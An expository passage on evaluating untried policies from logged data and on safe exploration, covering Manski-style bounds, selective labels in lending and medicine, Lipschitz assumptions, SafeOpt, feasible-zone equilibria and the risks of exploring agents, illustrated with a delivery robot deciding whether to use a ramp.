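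The noise is greatest when the old policy rarely took the action. If the other robot uses the ramp once in 1,000 days on average, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 days of records contain no ramp trips. Over several steps the weights multiply, and as Chen and colleagues point out, the average square of their product can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In the example it is 1.44 for a single choice, but about 1,560 for 20 such choices in a row. By a common rule of thumb, about 1,560 recorded sequences would then be about as informative as one sequence from the new policy.

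### When nobody took the action

If the other robot never used the ramp, the ramp's weight would involve a division by zero. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, handle this by splitting the value of a policy into two parts. The records determine the part that comes from supported actions. For the rest, the operators know only that each reward lies somewhere between a lowest value ℓ and a highest value u. If m is the new policy's total probability of taking unsupported actions, then

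$$V_{\text{supported}}+m\,\ell\;\;\le\;\;V(\pi)\;\;\le\;\;V_{\text{supported}}+m\,u$$

The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. The width of the interval is m(u − ℓ), where m is the weight on unsupported actions and u − ℓ is the range of outcomes. A policy that uses the ramp 30% of the time gets 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.56 from the corridor and between 0 and 0.30 from the ramp. Its value is between 0.56 and 0.86, so the operators cannot tell whether it is better or worse than always using the corridor, which is worth 0.80.

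More corridor trips would make the estimate of 0.56 more precise, but the interval would still be 0.30 wide. Using the ramp less often would not settle the comparison either, because if the policy uses it with probability p, the interval runs from 0.80 − 0.80p to 0.80 + 0.20p, which always includes 0.80.

The interval is still useful because it shows how much of the precision in the robot's estimate comes from its models rather than from the records. The models imply that the policy is worth between 0.785 and 0.83, but the records alone are consistent with any value from 0.56 to 0.86.

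Without such a calculation, researchers can easily miss where the data end. *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins* (Cao, 2026) studies digital twins, simulations of individual patients that predict the effects of different treatments. A twin's predictions look the same whether or not any similar patient received the treatment. In Cao's simulation of patients on a weight-loss drug, about 11% belonged to a group that never stopped taking it at the six-month check. Four twins trained on the same records disagreed about what would happen to the other patients if they stopped, with errors of up to 1.4 percentage points of body weight. A doubly robust correction reduced all of these errors to 0.04 points or less. No such correction was possible for the group that never stopped, and a standard statistical extrapolation for them was off by half a point and gave no warning.

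The operators can sometimes compare two policies without knowing the exact value of either. Suppose both policies use the ramp on the same 30% of days. On the other days, the first uses the corridor and the second hands the parcel to the porter, who succeeds 70% of the time. The first policy's value is between 0.56 and 0.86, and the second's is between 0.49 and 0.79. These intervals overlap, but the ramp contributes the same unknown amount to both values, so the first policy is better by exactly 0.07.

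Li proves that, without further assumptions, records determine the difference in value between two policies only if both policies take each action the records do not cover with the same probability. Li then built a rule that follows a new policy except where it disagrees with the old one and the records do not cover both choices. In each of five tests with gaps in the records, the rule made the difference measurable, although neither policy's own value was. But after allowing for sampling error, Li could not certify an improvement in any of the 15 tests on public data. The approach also does not reveal hidden errors about the actions the policies share, because those actions cancel out of the comparison.

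### Narrowing the interval with smoothness

The interval shrinks if the operators assume that similar situations have similar results. A common version is the Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the average result μ(x) can change as the situation x changes:

$$|\mu(x)-\mu(x')|\;\le\;L\,d(x,x')$$

Here d measures the distance between situations and L is the largest allowed rate of change. Suppose the robot carries loads of 30 kg, and another robot has used the ramp with loads of up to 20 kg, succeeding 90% of the time at 20 kg. If the success rate can change by at most 1 percentage point per kilogram, it is between 80% and 100% at 30 kg. The policy that uses the ramp 30% of the time is then worth between 0.80 and 0.86, so it is at least as good as the corridor. If the rate can change by 3 points per kilogram, it could be as low as 60% at 30 kg. The policy is then worth between 0.74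 and 0.86, and the operators again cannot rank the two.

The answer therefore depends on the choice of L, which the records cannot settle. They might show that success falls by less than 1 point per kilogram up to 20 kg, but the motor could still stall at 25 kg, and the records for lighter loads would be the same whether or not it did. The records can show that L is too small if success changes faster than L within the range they cover, but not that L is large enough outside that range. For this reason, *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (Koo, Stuart and colleagues, 2026) describes a value of L computed from the data as a benchmark rather than an estimate, and recommends reporting results for several values of L.

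Koo and colleagues applied this to a study of pesticide exposure and high blood pressure in 259 mothers in Salinas, California. They asked what would happen if the women's exposure to one class of pesticides, neonicotinoids, fell while their other exposures stayed the same. Women exposed to a lot of one pesticide were usually exposed to others as well, so the data included few women with low exposure to neonicotinoids and high exposure to the rest. With a 5% cut, a quarter of the new combinations lay outside the region the data covered, and with a 20% cut nearly half did. A standard method showed a benefit at every size of cut. They then allowed the risk of high blood pressure to change by up to 15 percentage points for each standard deviation of distance from the data. With that allowance, the benefit was distinguishable from zero only for cuts below 5%, where it was negligible.

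In their simulations, where the true effects were known, the standard method's 95% intervals contained the true effect as little as 60% of the time, and coverage did not steadily improve with larger samples. The Lipschitz intervals did much better, but when L was set to a quarter of its correct value, their coverage fell below 95% in four of six settings.

Later events sometimes provide a test. For example, a drug shortage might make patients stop a treatment that similar patients had always continued, and analysts could then compare the results with the earlier intervals. Cao shows that such a comparison can rule out overly optimistic assumptions, but passing it does not prove that an assumption holds for patients the data still do not cover.

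### Selective labels in lending and medicine

A lender learns whether an applicant would repay only if it grants the loan, and a hospital sees test results only for the patients it tests. A court that refuses bail never learns how the defendant would have behaved if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes, or labels, are recorded. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes can therefore be too high.

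Retraining on accepted cases can make a lender more confident in a false belief. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) give a simple example in which 90% of applicants belong to one group, 10% belong to a second, and everyone would repay. The lender's model has one adjustable number that sets how strongly it favours the second group over the first. If the lender starts with a slight preference for the second group, it lends only to that group, and everyone in it repays. Retraining on these loans pushes the number as high as it can go. The model then predicts that the second group will repay and the first will default, so the lender keeps refusing nine out of ten good customers. With data on everyone, retraining would have set the number to zero, and the lender would have accepted both groups.

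Valdrighi and colleagues propose training on the worst case for rejected applicants, using a Lipschitz condition to limit how bad that case can be. In a simulation based on American credit scores, data from earlier rounds of lending narrowed the range of possible repayment rates for rejected applicants to about 8 percentage points on average. They supplied the correct value of L in the main experiments, and they acknowledge that a lender with a fixed cutoff cannot learn L from accepted applicants alone. (One way to estimate it is to grant some loans that the lender would normally refuse.)

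*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) examines how missing outcomes affect estimates of a predictor's largest errors. It measures these errors by conditional value-at-risk, which in most of the experiments is the average error in the worst 5% of cases. The method assumes that the odds of an outcome differ by at most a factor of Γ between observed and hidden cases that look alike. For example, if 20% of borrowers default and Γ is 3, the default rate among similar applicants who were refused loans could be anywhere from 7.7% to 43%. Mansouri derives the exact range of risks that fit both the records and this limit.

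One experiment used 390,644 loan applications submitted to the American company LendingClub in 2012, of which 53,367 led to loans with known results. Among the granted loans, a model that gave extra weight to defaults had the lowest tail risk of three candidates, at 0.66. Across all applicants, its estimated risk was 0.81, the highest of the three, even assuming that applicants with unknown results would default at the same rate as borrowers with the same features. That estimate relies on extrapolation, because nearly half of the applicants had credit scores below 660, and no one with a score that low had received a loan.

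Mansouri therefore ran a second experiment with known loan results, hiding about 55% of them in 20 different ways. The chance of hiding a result depended on whether the borrower had defaulted. With the correct limit, Γ = 3, the intervals ranked 37 of 60 pairs of models correctly, left 23 undecided and made no mistakes. Assuming no difference between hidden and observed cases (Γ = 1) ranked all 120 pairs in a larger set, but 16 of the rankings were wrong. Before any allowance for sampling error, intervals based on a Γ below 2 never contained the true risk. The original loan records would not have shown that such a limit was too low.

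Some hidden outcomes are more informative than others. If a model predicts a 50% chance of default, its squared error is 0.25 whether or not the borrower defaults, so learning the outcome adds no information about the error. If it predicts 10%, the error is 0.01 if the borrower repays and 0.81 if the borrower defaults. Mansouri's rule ranks hidden cases by how much the outcome could change the large errors, multiplied by how uncertain the outcome is and divided by the cost of finding it out. In the experiment with known results, revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about the size of the large errors across the 20 versions. Revealing the same number at random removed 16%.

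This rule applies to outcomes that exist but are missing from the record, such as the later health of a patient who moved to another hospital. But a refused applicant has no repayment history on the refused loan for the lender to look up. An expert could guess what would have happened, but that guess would not be the same kind of evidence as a recorded outcome.

### Hidden causes behind the other actor's choices

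Records can also mislead even when they contain many examples of the action. Suppose the ramp succeeds 90% of the time on dry days and 20% on wet days, and half of all days are wet. The porter uses the ramp only on dry days and doesn't record the weather, so the log shows a 90% success rate. The robot would use the ramp in all weather and succeed only 55% of the time.

Importance weighting does not fix this, because its weights depend only on recorded information. If the log included the weather, the operators would see that the log contained no ramp trips on wet days, and they would know only that the overall success rate was between 45% and 95%. Because the log leaves out the weather, they don't see this gap and get a precise but wrong answer.

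Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found what looks like a medical example of this. They trained three AI models to predict from electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, which patients would need a stent or bypass operation. The training data came from emergency patients who had undergone an invasive test of their heart arteries. Among tested patients, the models had AUCs between 0.74 and 0.77. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5.

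Schubert and colleagues then applied the models to about 66,000 emergency visits in which the patient had not been tested. The models had to identify patients who would die or have another serious heart problem within 30 days. The AUC was now between 0.38 and 0.48, worse than guessing. They attribute this to information that doctors had and the models lacked. A doctor may order the invasive test for a patient with a normal ECG if the symptoms or blood results are worrying. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore go with serious disease, and a model can learn to treat it as a warning sign.

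The two groups had different outcome measures, so the drop in performance may partly reflect that difference. But a further experiment supports the explanation. Models trained on types of heart attack that usually show up on an ECG scored 0.68 to 0.71 on untested patients, while a model trained on unstable angina, which often doesn't show up, scored 0.31. In a simulation, weighting by the ECG alone did not correct the reversal, but weighting by both the ECG and the doctors' hidden information did.

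Records can show that a model is wrong even when unrecorded factors influenced both the choices and the results. In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) look for cases where a simulation must be wrong whatever those factors were, because using the records to certify that it is correct would require strong assumptions, such as that no such factors existed. Their test extends Manski's bounds to sequences of actions, and they used intensive-care records to apply it to a simulator of human physiology.

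Suppose the porter uses the ramp on a share p of days and succeeds on a share y of those trips. The ramp's success rate over all days is then at least py, if every untried day would have been a failure, and at most py + (1 − p), if every untried day would have been a success. The table shows these limits for a long record in which the porter's success rate happens to match the ramp's true rate over all days. In the robot's models, the ramp's success rate is between 75% and 90%.

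| Share of days the porter uses the ramp | Possible success rates, case B (30% ramp) | Possible success rates, case A (95% ramp) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3–93% | 10–100% |
| 50% | 15–65% | 48–98% |
| 95% | 29–34% | 90.3–95.3% |

If the porter uses the ramp on 10% of days, the records refute none of the robot's models. At 50%, they refute all of them in case B but not in case A. The porter has to use the ramp on at least 36% of days to expose the hazard in case B, and on almost 95% of days to expose the opportunity in case A.

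## Inferring the unvisited from nearby experience

If nobody has ever used the ramp, the operators have no records to compare with the robot's models. They may still learn something about the ramp from the robot's trips on other slopes, if similar slopes give similar results.

Suppose the corridor slopes 2 degrees and the ramp 8, and the operators assume that the success rate changes by at most 10 percentage points per degree. This is the Lipschitz condition from the previous section, with slope as the measure of distance. Since the success rate in the corridor is 80%, the rate on the ramp must be between 20% and 100%. All the robot's models are consistent with that range, as are cases A and B, so the corridor data don't rule out any of them.

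Suppose the building also has a floor with a 6-degree slope, and the robot succeeds on 45% of its trips there. The ramp is 2 degrees steeper, so by the smoothness assumption the robot's success rate on it is between 25% and 65%. Every model in the robot's set predicts 75% or more, so the robot can conclude that they are all wrong without trying the ramp. The earlier proof that the error cannot be detected from the log no longer applies, because the assumption rules out a world in which the robot succeeds 45% of the time on the floor and 75% on the ramp.

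If the assumption is right, testing the floor will always expose the hazard in case B. The floor's success rate must be within 20 points of the ramp's 30% and within 40 points of the corridor's 80%, so it must be 40–50%. From that, the robot can infer that the ramp's rate is at most 70%. The opportunity in case A is harder to infer. Even a perfect record on the 6-degree floor would show only that the ramp succeeds at least 80% of the time, and some of the robot's models already predict more than that. To refute the 90% model without using the ramp, the robot would need a floor within 1 degree of the ramp's slope.

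The robot also had to try the 6-degree floor, which a max-min robot would not do, because before the first trip the floor's worst possible success rate is 40%, half the corridor's. If 45% of trips on the floor succeed, the operators need about 80 trips, including about 44 failures, to be 95% confident that the floor's true rate is below 55% and the ramp's therefore below 75%. Testing the ramp directly took 12 trips and about eight failures, so testing the floor instead is safer only if a failure there does much less damage than a failure on the ramp.

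### Expanding a safe zone step by step

An agent can repeat this kind of inference, using each new result to decide where it may safely go next. A well-known algorithm of this type is SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. Engineers have used it and its variants to tune robot controllers and deep brain stimulation. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe how it works:

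1. The agent starts with at least one option that is known to be safe, meaning that its result is no worse than a threshold h.
2. It fits a Gaussian process to its results so far. This is a statistical model that gives a prediction for every option and a band of uncertainty around it, which is narrow near options the agent has tried and wide elsewhere.
3. It adds to its safe zone every option that must be safe if the band and the Lipschitz constant L are right.
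4. It picks out the options in the zone that might be the best, and those that might enlarge the zone if they turn out well. It tries whichever of these has the widest band, then returns to step 2.

In step 3, an option x′ joins the zone if some option x already in the zone satisfies

$$\ell(x)-L\,d(x,x')\;\ge\;h$$

where ℓ(x) is the lower end of the band at x and d is the distance between the two options.

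Suppose the delivery robot's operators will accept any route with a success rate of at least 40%. The corridor's 80% success rate extends the zone to slopes of up to 6 degrees, so the 6-degree floor just qualifies. In case B, the robot succeeds on the floor 45% of the time, which extends the zone by only half a degree. The ramp's true success rate is below the threshold, so the zone never reaches the ramp as long as the smoothness assumption and the bands are right. The robot detects the hazard by inference, without visiting the ramp. In case A, the robot must succeed on the floor at least 75% of the time, so the zone extends to at least 9.5 degrees and the robot can discover the opportunity by trying the ramp.

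The safe zone allows the robot to leave the corridor, but the robot does so because step 4 favours uncertain options. A max-min robot with the same zone would stay in the corridor. By following step 4, the robot gives up some reward, since each trip on the 45% floor loses an average of 0.35 of a delivery.

Even with the right assumptions, the agent may never reach the best option. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) proves that its version of SafeOpt comes close to the best option it can reach from its starting zone by a chain of safe steps. The agent won't reach an excellent route if a wide stretch of bad ones separates it from that zone.

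SafeOpt chooses among settings that it can switch between freely, but a robot has to travel through some places to reach others. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, trace how later algorithms dealt with this. SafeMDP took the robot's movements into account, and GoOSE directed the exploration towards a goal. The paper's own method also allows for random movements, such as skidding. A state counts as safe to visit only if the state itself is safe, the robot can get there without passing through unsafe states, and the robot has a guaranteed way back to the starting zone, so that it doesn't get trapped.

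### An equilibrium between the zone and the model

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) determines how far such a zone can grow in environments where each action in each state has only one possible result.

They start from an "uncertain model", which lists the possible next states for every state and action. The model is well calibrated if the true next state is always on the list, and misspecified if it isn't. A "feasible zone" is a set of state-action pairs with two properties:

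- Every state in the zone satisfies the safety constraint.
- Whichever of the listed next states occurs, the agent will have an action available that is also in the zone.

An agent that stays in a feasible zone can continue safely forever if the model is well calibrated. The maximum feasible zone is the union of all feasible zones under a given model.

Yang and colleagues then prove that new data can enlarge a maximum zone only if they rule out a possible next state for some pair outside it. Suppose the data shortened the lists only for pairs inside the zone, but the agent could now add new pairs. Every next state listed for the new pairs would have to lie in the enlarged zone. But their lists haven't changed, so the agent could have added them before, and the original zone would not have been the maximum.

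The agent collects all its data inside the zone, so it needs an assumption that connects the inside to the outside. Yang and colleagues conclude that the environment must have some form of continuity, and they use a Lipschitz condition, under which similar actions in similar states lead to similar next states. However, their proof shows only that some connection is necessary, and a known physical formula with a few unknown numbers could also provide one.

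Their method, called safe equilibrium exploration, alternates between finding the maximum feasible zone under the agent's current model and exploring that zone fully to shorten the model's lists of possible next states. For each state-action pair inside the zone, the agent keeps only the next state it observed. For pairs outside, it removes any next state that would break the Lipschitz condition. Finding every such state is computationally intractable in general, so the practical version removes a next state only if it is too far from all the remaining possibilities for some other pair.

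The lists never get longer and the zone never shrinks. If there are finitely many states and actions, the process must stop, at a zone Z and a model f̂ that satisfy

$$Z=Z^{*}(\hat f),\qquad \hat f=\hat f^{*}(Z,\hat f_0;L)$$

The first equation means that Z is the largest zone the model allows. The second means that f̂ is the most precise model the agent can derive from its starting model f̂₀, the constant L and data in Z. This resembles a self-confirming equilibrium. The agent may still be unsure about much of the environment outside Z, and Z may be smaller than the zone it could use if it knew the true environment.

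Yang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated control tasks and report no safety violations. On a simple task, controlling an object's position and speed, the zone grew to its maximum size in eight rounds. It reached 96% of its maximum for a unicycle avoiding an obstacle, but only 52% for a pendulum.

The outcome depended heavily on the Lipschitz constant. The position-and-speed task has a true constant of 1.73.

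| Assumed constant | Rounds before stopping | Share of the largest possible zone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 (correct) | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.1% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.8% |

An overestimate of 10% did little harm, but one of 16% ended the exploration almost at once. Starting knowledge mattered just as much. In the main test, the agent knew the exact dynamics in a small region around the resting point. When Yang and colleagues reduced that region to a single point, the final zone reached only 0.04% of its possible size.

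These experiments show how the method behaves when its assumptions hold. In the position-and-speed task, the starting model included the true next states by construction, along with others around them. None of the reported tests set the Lipschitz constant below its true value, which is the error that could make the agent unsafe.

### A cliff just outside the zone

Suppose the robot succeeds 60% of the time on the 6-degree floor, so its success rate falls by only 5 points per degree between the corridor and the floor. The operators' limit of 10 points per degree looks generous, and it implies a success rate of at least 40% on the ramp, so the ramp is included in the safe zone. But the robot's wheels lose their grip at 7 degrees, and its true success rate on the ramp is 30%, as in case B. The first sign of the error is a series of failures when the robot uses the ramp.

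Like the motor that might stall under a heavier load, this loss of grip doesn't show up in the robot's earlier trips. A wrong Lipschitz constant can therefore be as hard to notice as the error it was supposed to help detect.

A larger constant only partly solves the problem. With a limit of 15 points per degree, the 60% floor no longer brings the ramp into the zone. But suppose the building has floors of every slope, and the robot works its way up to just below 7 degrees, where it still succeeds 55% of the time. That result extends the zone by another degree, past the edge and up to the ramp. With a limit of 100 points per degree, the zone would still extend 0.15 degrees past the edge. No finite constant is correct for a sudden drop, so a larger one only makes the steps shorter. Short steps help if going slightly too far does only slight damage, which may be true of wheel grip but not of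 a cliff.

An overestimate makes the zone too small. With a limit of 20 points per degree, the corridor's 80% extends the zone only to 4 degrees. If the building has no slope between 2 and 4 degrees, the robot never tries the 6-degree floor, and in case A it never finds the opportunity on the ramp. The corridor log doesn't show that the limit is too strict.

The choice of distance can go wrong in the same way. The operators compared the routes by slope alone, but the floor might be rough concrete and the ramp smooth metal. If the robot has never driven on metal, the operators can't learn from its log that the surface matters. The robot would then treat the ramp as similar to the floor when driving on it is very different.

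Yang and colleagues point out that even if the true dynamics are missing from the model, the agent stays safe as long as the model's worst prediction is at least as dangerous as the truth for every state and action. This condition is weaker than requiring the model to contain the truth, but operators can't check it without knowing how dangerous the unvisited places are. Yang and colleagues also recommend starting with an overestimate of the Lipschitz constant and lowering it until the zone is useful, without going below the true value. In their first task, lowering the constant from 2.00 to 1.90 expands the zone from 1% to 100%, so there is a strong incentive to lower it. But the agent gets no warning if the constant falls below the true value. They suggest estimating the constant from the steepest changes in existing records, which would miss a cliff if the records stop short of it.

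Newer methods rely on similar assumptions. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) assumes a known Lipschitz constant and a starting set of safe states. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) assumes a limit on how fast rewards can fall and gives the agent a safe fallback action.

### How often wrong settings cause violations

Fiedler and colleagues measured what happens when SafeOpt's smoothness settings are wrong. Besides the Lipschitz constant, the algorithm needs an upper limit on the function's RKHS norm, which is roughly a measure of how large the function is and how sharply it varies, relative to the Gaussian process's assumptions. This limit determines how wide the uncertainty bands must be. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive it from ordinary engineering knowledge, and all the implementations they know of use a rule of thumb instead,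 such as setting the band at two standard deviations.

The experiment ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each of 100 randomly generated functions with a norm of 10. The versions with an explicit norm limit were supposed to keep the chance of any unsafe trial below 1%.

| Setting | Runs that could not start exploring | Runs with a violation, all functions | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
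|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb (two standard deviations) | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Norm limit 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Norm limit 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Norm limit 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

With the limit set at a quarter of the true norm, the average violation rate was still below 1%. But the guarantee is meant to hold for each function, and on the worst one the rate was 13 times the promised maximum. A designer who checked only the average over many environments would miss this. The unsafe settings also achieved better final performance than the correct one, so a designer tuning for performance would tend to choose them.

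Uncertainty intervals can be much too narrow even when nothing goes wrong. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues, 2026) simulates a controller that starts with a simple linear model and learns the rest of the system's behaviour as it explores. In a test with two state variables, its safe zone grew by 27.7% over 12 rounds without any violations. But in the first three rounds, intervals that should have contained the true value at 95% of test points contained it at only 37%. The lack of violations therefore doesn't show that the safety calculations were sound in those rounds.

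The same study compared kernels, the part of a Gaussian process that specifies how closely the results at two points should be related. A kernel that matched the true function gave intervals that covered all the test points. With a popular general-purpose kernel, the 95% intervals covered only 34% of the points, although the predictions were fairly accurate on average. Tonini and colleagues recommend checking coverage regularly and widening the intervals when it is too low. This can correct the intervals where the agent has test data, but the checks would not detect a cliff beyond those data.

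Another approach is to estimate the norm while exploring. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, generate many random functions that fit the results so far and use a norm near the top of their range as the limit for the true function's norm. They prove that this limit is high enough with a chosen probability, and used the method to tune a controller for a real inverted pendulum. The proof assumes that, given the data, the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. If the random functions mostly change gradually and the true one drops sharply somewhere, the estimate can be too low, and the results from inside the zone may not reveal this.

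Fiedler and colleagues avoid the norm in their own algorithm. It decides what is safe using only the Lipschitz constant and a limit E on the measurement error. If a trial at x gave the result y, the algorithm accepts x′ as safe when

$$y-E-L\,d(x,x')\;\ge\;h$$

The true value at x is at least y − E, and the value at x′ can be lower by at most L times the distance, so the value at x′ must be at least h. This version had no violations, and only 0.018% of runs could not start exploring. Its final performance was 90.9%, better than any setting in the table. But Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10%, which is impossible for an unknown environment. They also point out that estimating L by experiment requires trials that must already be safe.

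Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving the constant from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. The delivery robot's operators could ask the wheel manufacturer for its grip test results. These would show the edge at 7 degrees if the manufacturer had tested the wheels on steeper slopes.

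## Deliberate probing and its price

The operators can also learn about the ramp by sending the robot up it. In case B, where trips up the ramp succeed 30% of the time, four trips would fail 2.8 times on average, against 0.8 for four trips through the corridor. Most operators would accept two extra lost deliveries. But suppose one ramp failure in ten is a fall that wrecks the robot beyond repair. Each trip then has a 7% chance of destroying the robot, and over four trips the chance is 1 − 0.93⁴, or about 25%.

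In case A, where the ramp succeeds 95% of the time, the expected number of failures in four trips is 0.2. The expected gain from these trips exceeds the expected loss, even before the operators use what they have learned. But the operators cannot know beforehand which case they are in, and the robot's models are a poor guide to the losses. As noted earlier, they understate the expected loss in case B tenfold, and none of them includes the possibility of a fall.

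### When a probe is worth its price

Suppose the operators know the case is either A or B. Four trips distinguish them fairly well, since at least three trips succeed 99% of the time in case A and only 8% of the time in case B. If the ramp is good, the robot gains 55 deliveries a year, but if it is bad, the operators lose two deliveries and have a 25% chance of losing the robot and everything it would have delivered later. The 12-trip test described earlier would raise that chance to 58%.

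The table compares these gains and losses, ignoring the small chance that the operators draw the wrong conclusion from four trips. The last column gives the highest probability of case B at which the probe is still worthwhile on average.

| Situation | Gain in case A (deliveries) | Expected loss in case B (deliveries) | Highest probability of case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot, one year, all failures repairable | 55 | 2 | 96% |
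| One robot, one year, one failure in ten irreparable | 55 | 76 | 42% |
| One robot, ten years, one failure in ten irreparable | 548 | 738 | 43% |
| 100 robots, one year, one robot probes, one failure in ten irreparable | 5,475 | 76 | 99% |

If all failures are repairable, an agent with a long future should explore early, because it has more time to use what it learns. In that case, the probe would be worthwhile over ten years unless the operators were more than 99% sure of case B. But when a failure can be permanent, a longer future also raises the loss, so the third row is almost the same as the second.

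A fleet changes the calculation much more, because only one robot takes the risk and all of them can use the information. This assumes that a failed probe harms only the robot that makes it, which would not be true if the robot could start a fire.

The operators still need a probability for case B, and they cannot get one from the corridor log. A max-min robot does not use such probabilities and stays in the corridor in all four situations.

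### Why an agent that must learn everything destroys itself

A designer might try to avoid this gamble by building an agent that is certain to find the best policy eventually. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that this guarantee has a severe downside. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward eventually comes as close as you like to the best it could still achieve from its current position. Even a wrecked robot meets this standard, because no policy could do any better from there. The standard is still demanding, because the agent must meet it in every computable environment, meaning any that a computer program could describe.

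The theorem applies to any event, including the agent's own destruction. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed course of action would have at least a fixed probability ε of causing the event within a set number of steps. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if its own destruction becomes inaccessible, as with a robot whose locked wheels keep it from falling off a ramp but also from delivering anything.

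Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the proof needs the "No Heaven" assumption that no course of action in the true environment leads to rewards close to 1 forever. An agent that found such a course of action could safely stop exploring, because nothing better would be left to find.

To see why the agent must keep trying everything, suppose the delivery robot makes nine trips up the ramp and then never goes back, although it passes the ramp every day. Imagine a second world identical to the real one until the tenth trip, after which every reward is 1 forever. The robot never makes that trip, so it sees and does the same things in both worlds. In the second world, one more trip would always bring perfect rewards, and the gap between those and the robot's actual rewards never closes, so the robot is not asymptotically optimal there. The second world is computable, so an agent with the guarantee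 must make the tenth trip. The same argument applies to every later trip.

This construction reverses the dogmatic prior, in which an imagined environment punishes every departure from the agent's habits. Here the imagined environment rewards one more departure, and the agent can never rule that environment out.

The rest of the proof is short. If each attempt causes the event with probability at least ε, the chance that the event has still not happened after n separate attempts is at most

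$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

which shrinks to zero as n grows. With the 7% risk per trip in case B, the robot has less than one chance in 1,000 of surviving 100 trips. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that only have to become optimal on average over time. For these agents, the event either happens or stops being accessible on a regular basis.

One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, and although it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity, he never jumped, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to.

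The theorem covers fewer agents than its title might suggest. It does not apply to agents such as AIXI that maximise expected reward under their own beliefs, because they may decide to stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until an unknown date and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, so that each step counts 10% less than the one before, trying the uncertain action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the date will never come. Another try would then be worth at most 0.46, so the agent gives up and never discovers the higher reward if the true date is step 200.

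The theorem also does not apply to agents that can rule out some environments in advance. Much of reinforcement learning assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so no mistake is permanent. The smoothness assumptions behind SafeOpt also exclude a sudden heaven at the top of the ramp. An agent can also aim for less, as Cohen and colleagues' own agent, Mentee, does by leaving exploration to a mentor. The theorem concerns what happens in unlimited time, so it is no reason to refuse four trips up a ramp. It does mean that designers cannot have an agent that is guaranteed both to find every unseen opportunity in every possible world and to survive there with its abilities intact.

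### Limiting the number of failures

Operators often limit how frequently an agent may experiment. If the robot may use the ramp on only 1% of days, four trips take an average of 400 days. The limit gives the operators time to prepare and to stop the experiment, but it doesn't change the evidence they get from four trips or the 25% chance of losing the robot during those trips.

A limit on failures protects the robot better. If the operators stop after the first failure, the chance of losing the robot in case B is only 10%. But it then makes only 1.4 trips on average, so the operators learn less. A failure on the first trip is 14 times as likely in case B as in case A, which is strong evidence for case B if those are the only possibilities. But it is only 2.8 times as likely in case B as under the model that puts the ramp's success rate at 75%, so it would not refute that model.

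Limiting how far the robot goes can help if small departures do less damage. Cohen and colleagues list two such rules from earlier research: take only actions that will probably let the agent return to where it was, or only those that will probably lead to states similar to familiar ones. Both rules depend on the agent's beliefs about places it hasn't visited. The operators might also find a safer version of the probe, such as sending an empty robot a metre up the ramp on a rope. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes something similar for lenders, who could take intermediate actions that give noisier information about an applicant than a full loan would. How closely the test resembles the real action matters more than the noise, because an empty robot may climb a ramp on which a loaded one would slip.

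### A safe policy to fall back on

An agent can take more risk if it can return to a policy that is known to be safe. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, built an algorithm called SOOPER on this idea. Its tasks have a reward to maximise and a separate cost, such as hitting obstacles, that must stay within a budget d. The agent starts with a cautious policy from old data or a simulator, which keeps to the budget but may earn little reward. Before each exploratory action, it checks whether

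$$c_{<t}+\gamma^{t}\,Q(s_t,a_t)\;<\;d$$

Here c is the cost so far in the current episode, and Q is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes the action and then follows the cautious policy. The discount factor γ gives later costs less weight. If the sum is below the budget, the agent takes the action; otherwise it follows the cautious policy.

This check lets the agent visit places that the cautious policy avoids, as long as it can still safely switch back to that policy. SOOPER encourages these visits by adding a bonus for uncertainty during planning. It therefore chooses where to go optimistically and when to switch back pessimistically. In planning, a simulated episode ends as soon as the agent would need the cautious policy, and the agent receives that policy's worst-case reward. The agent therefore learns to avoid needing the cautious policy whenever it can safely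 do better without it.

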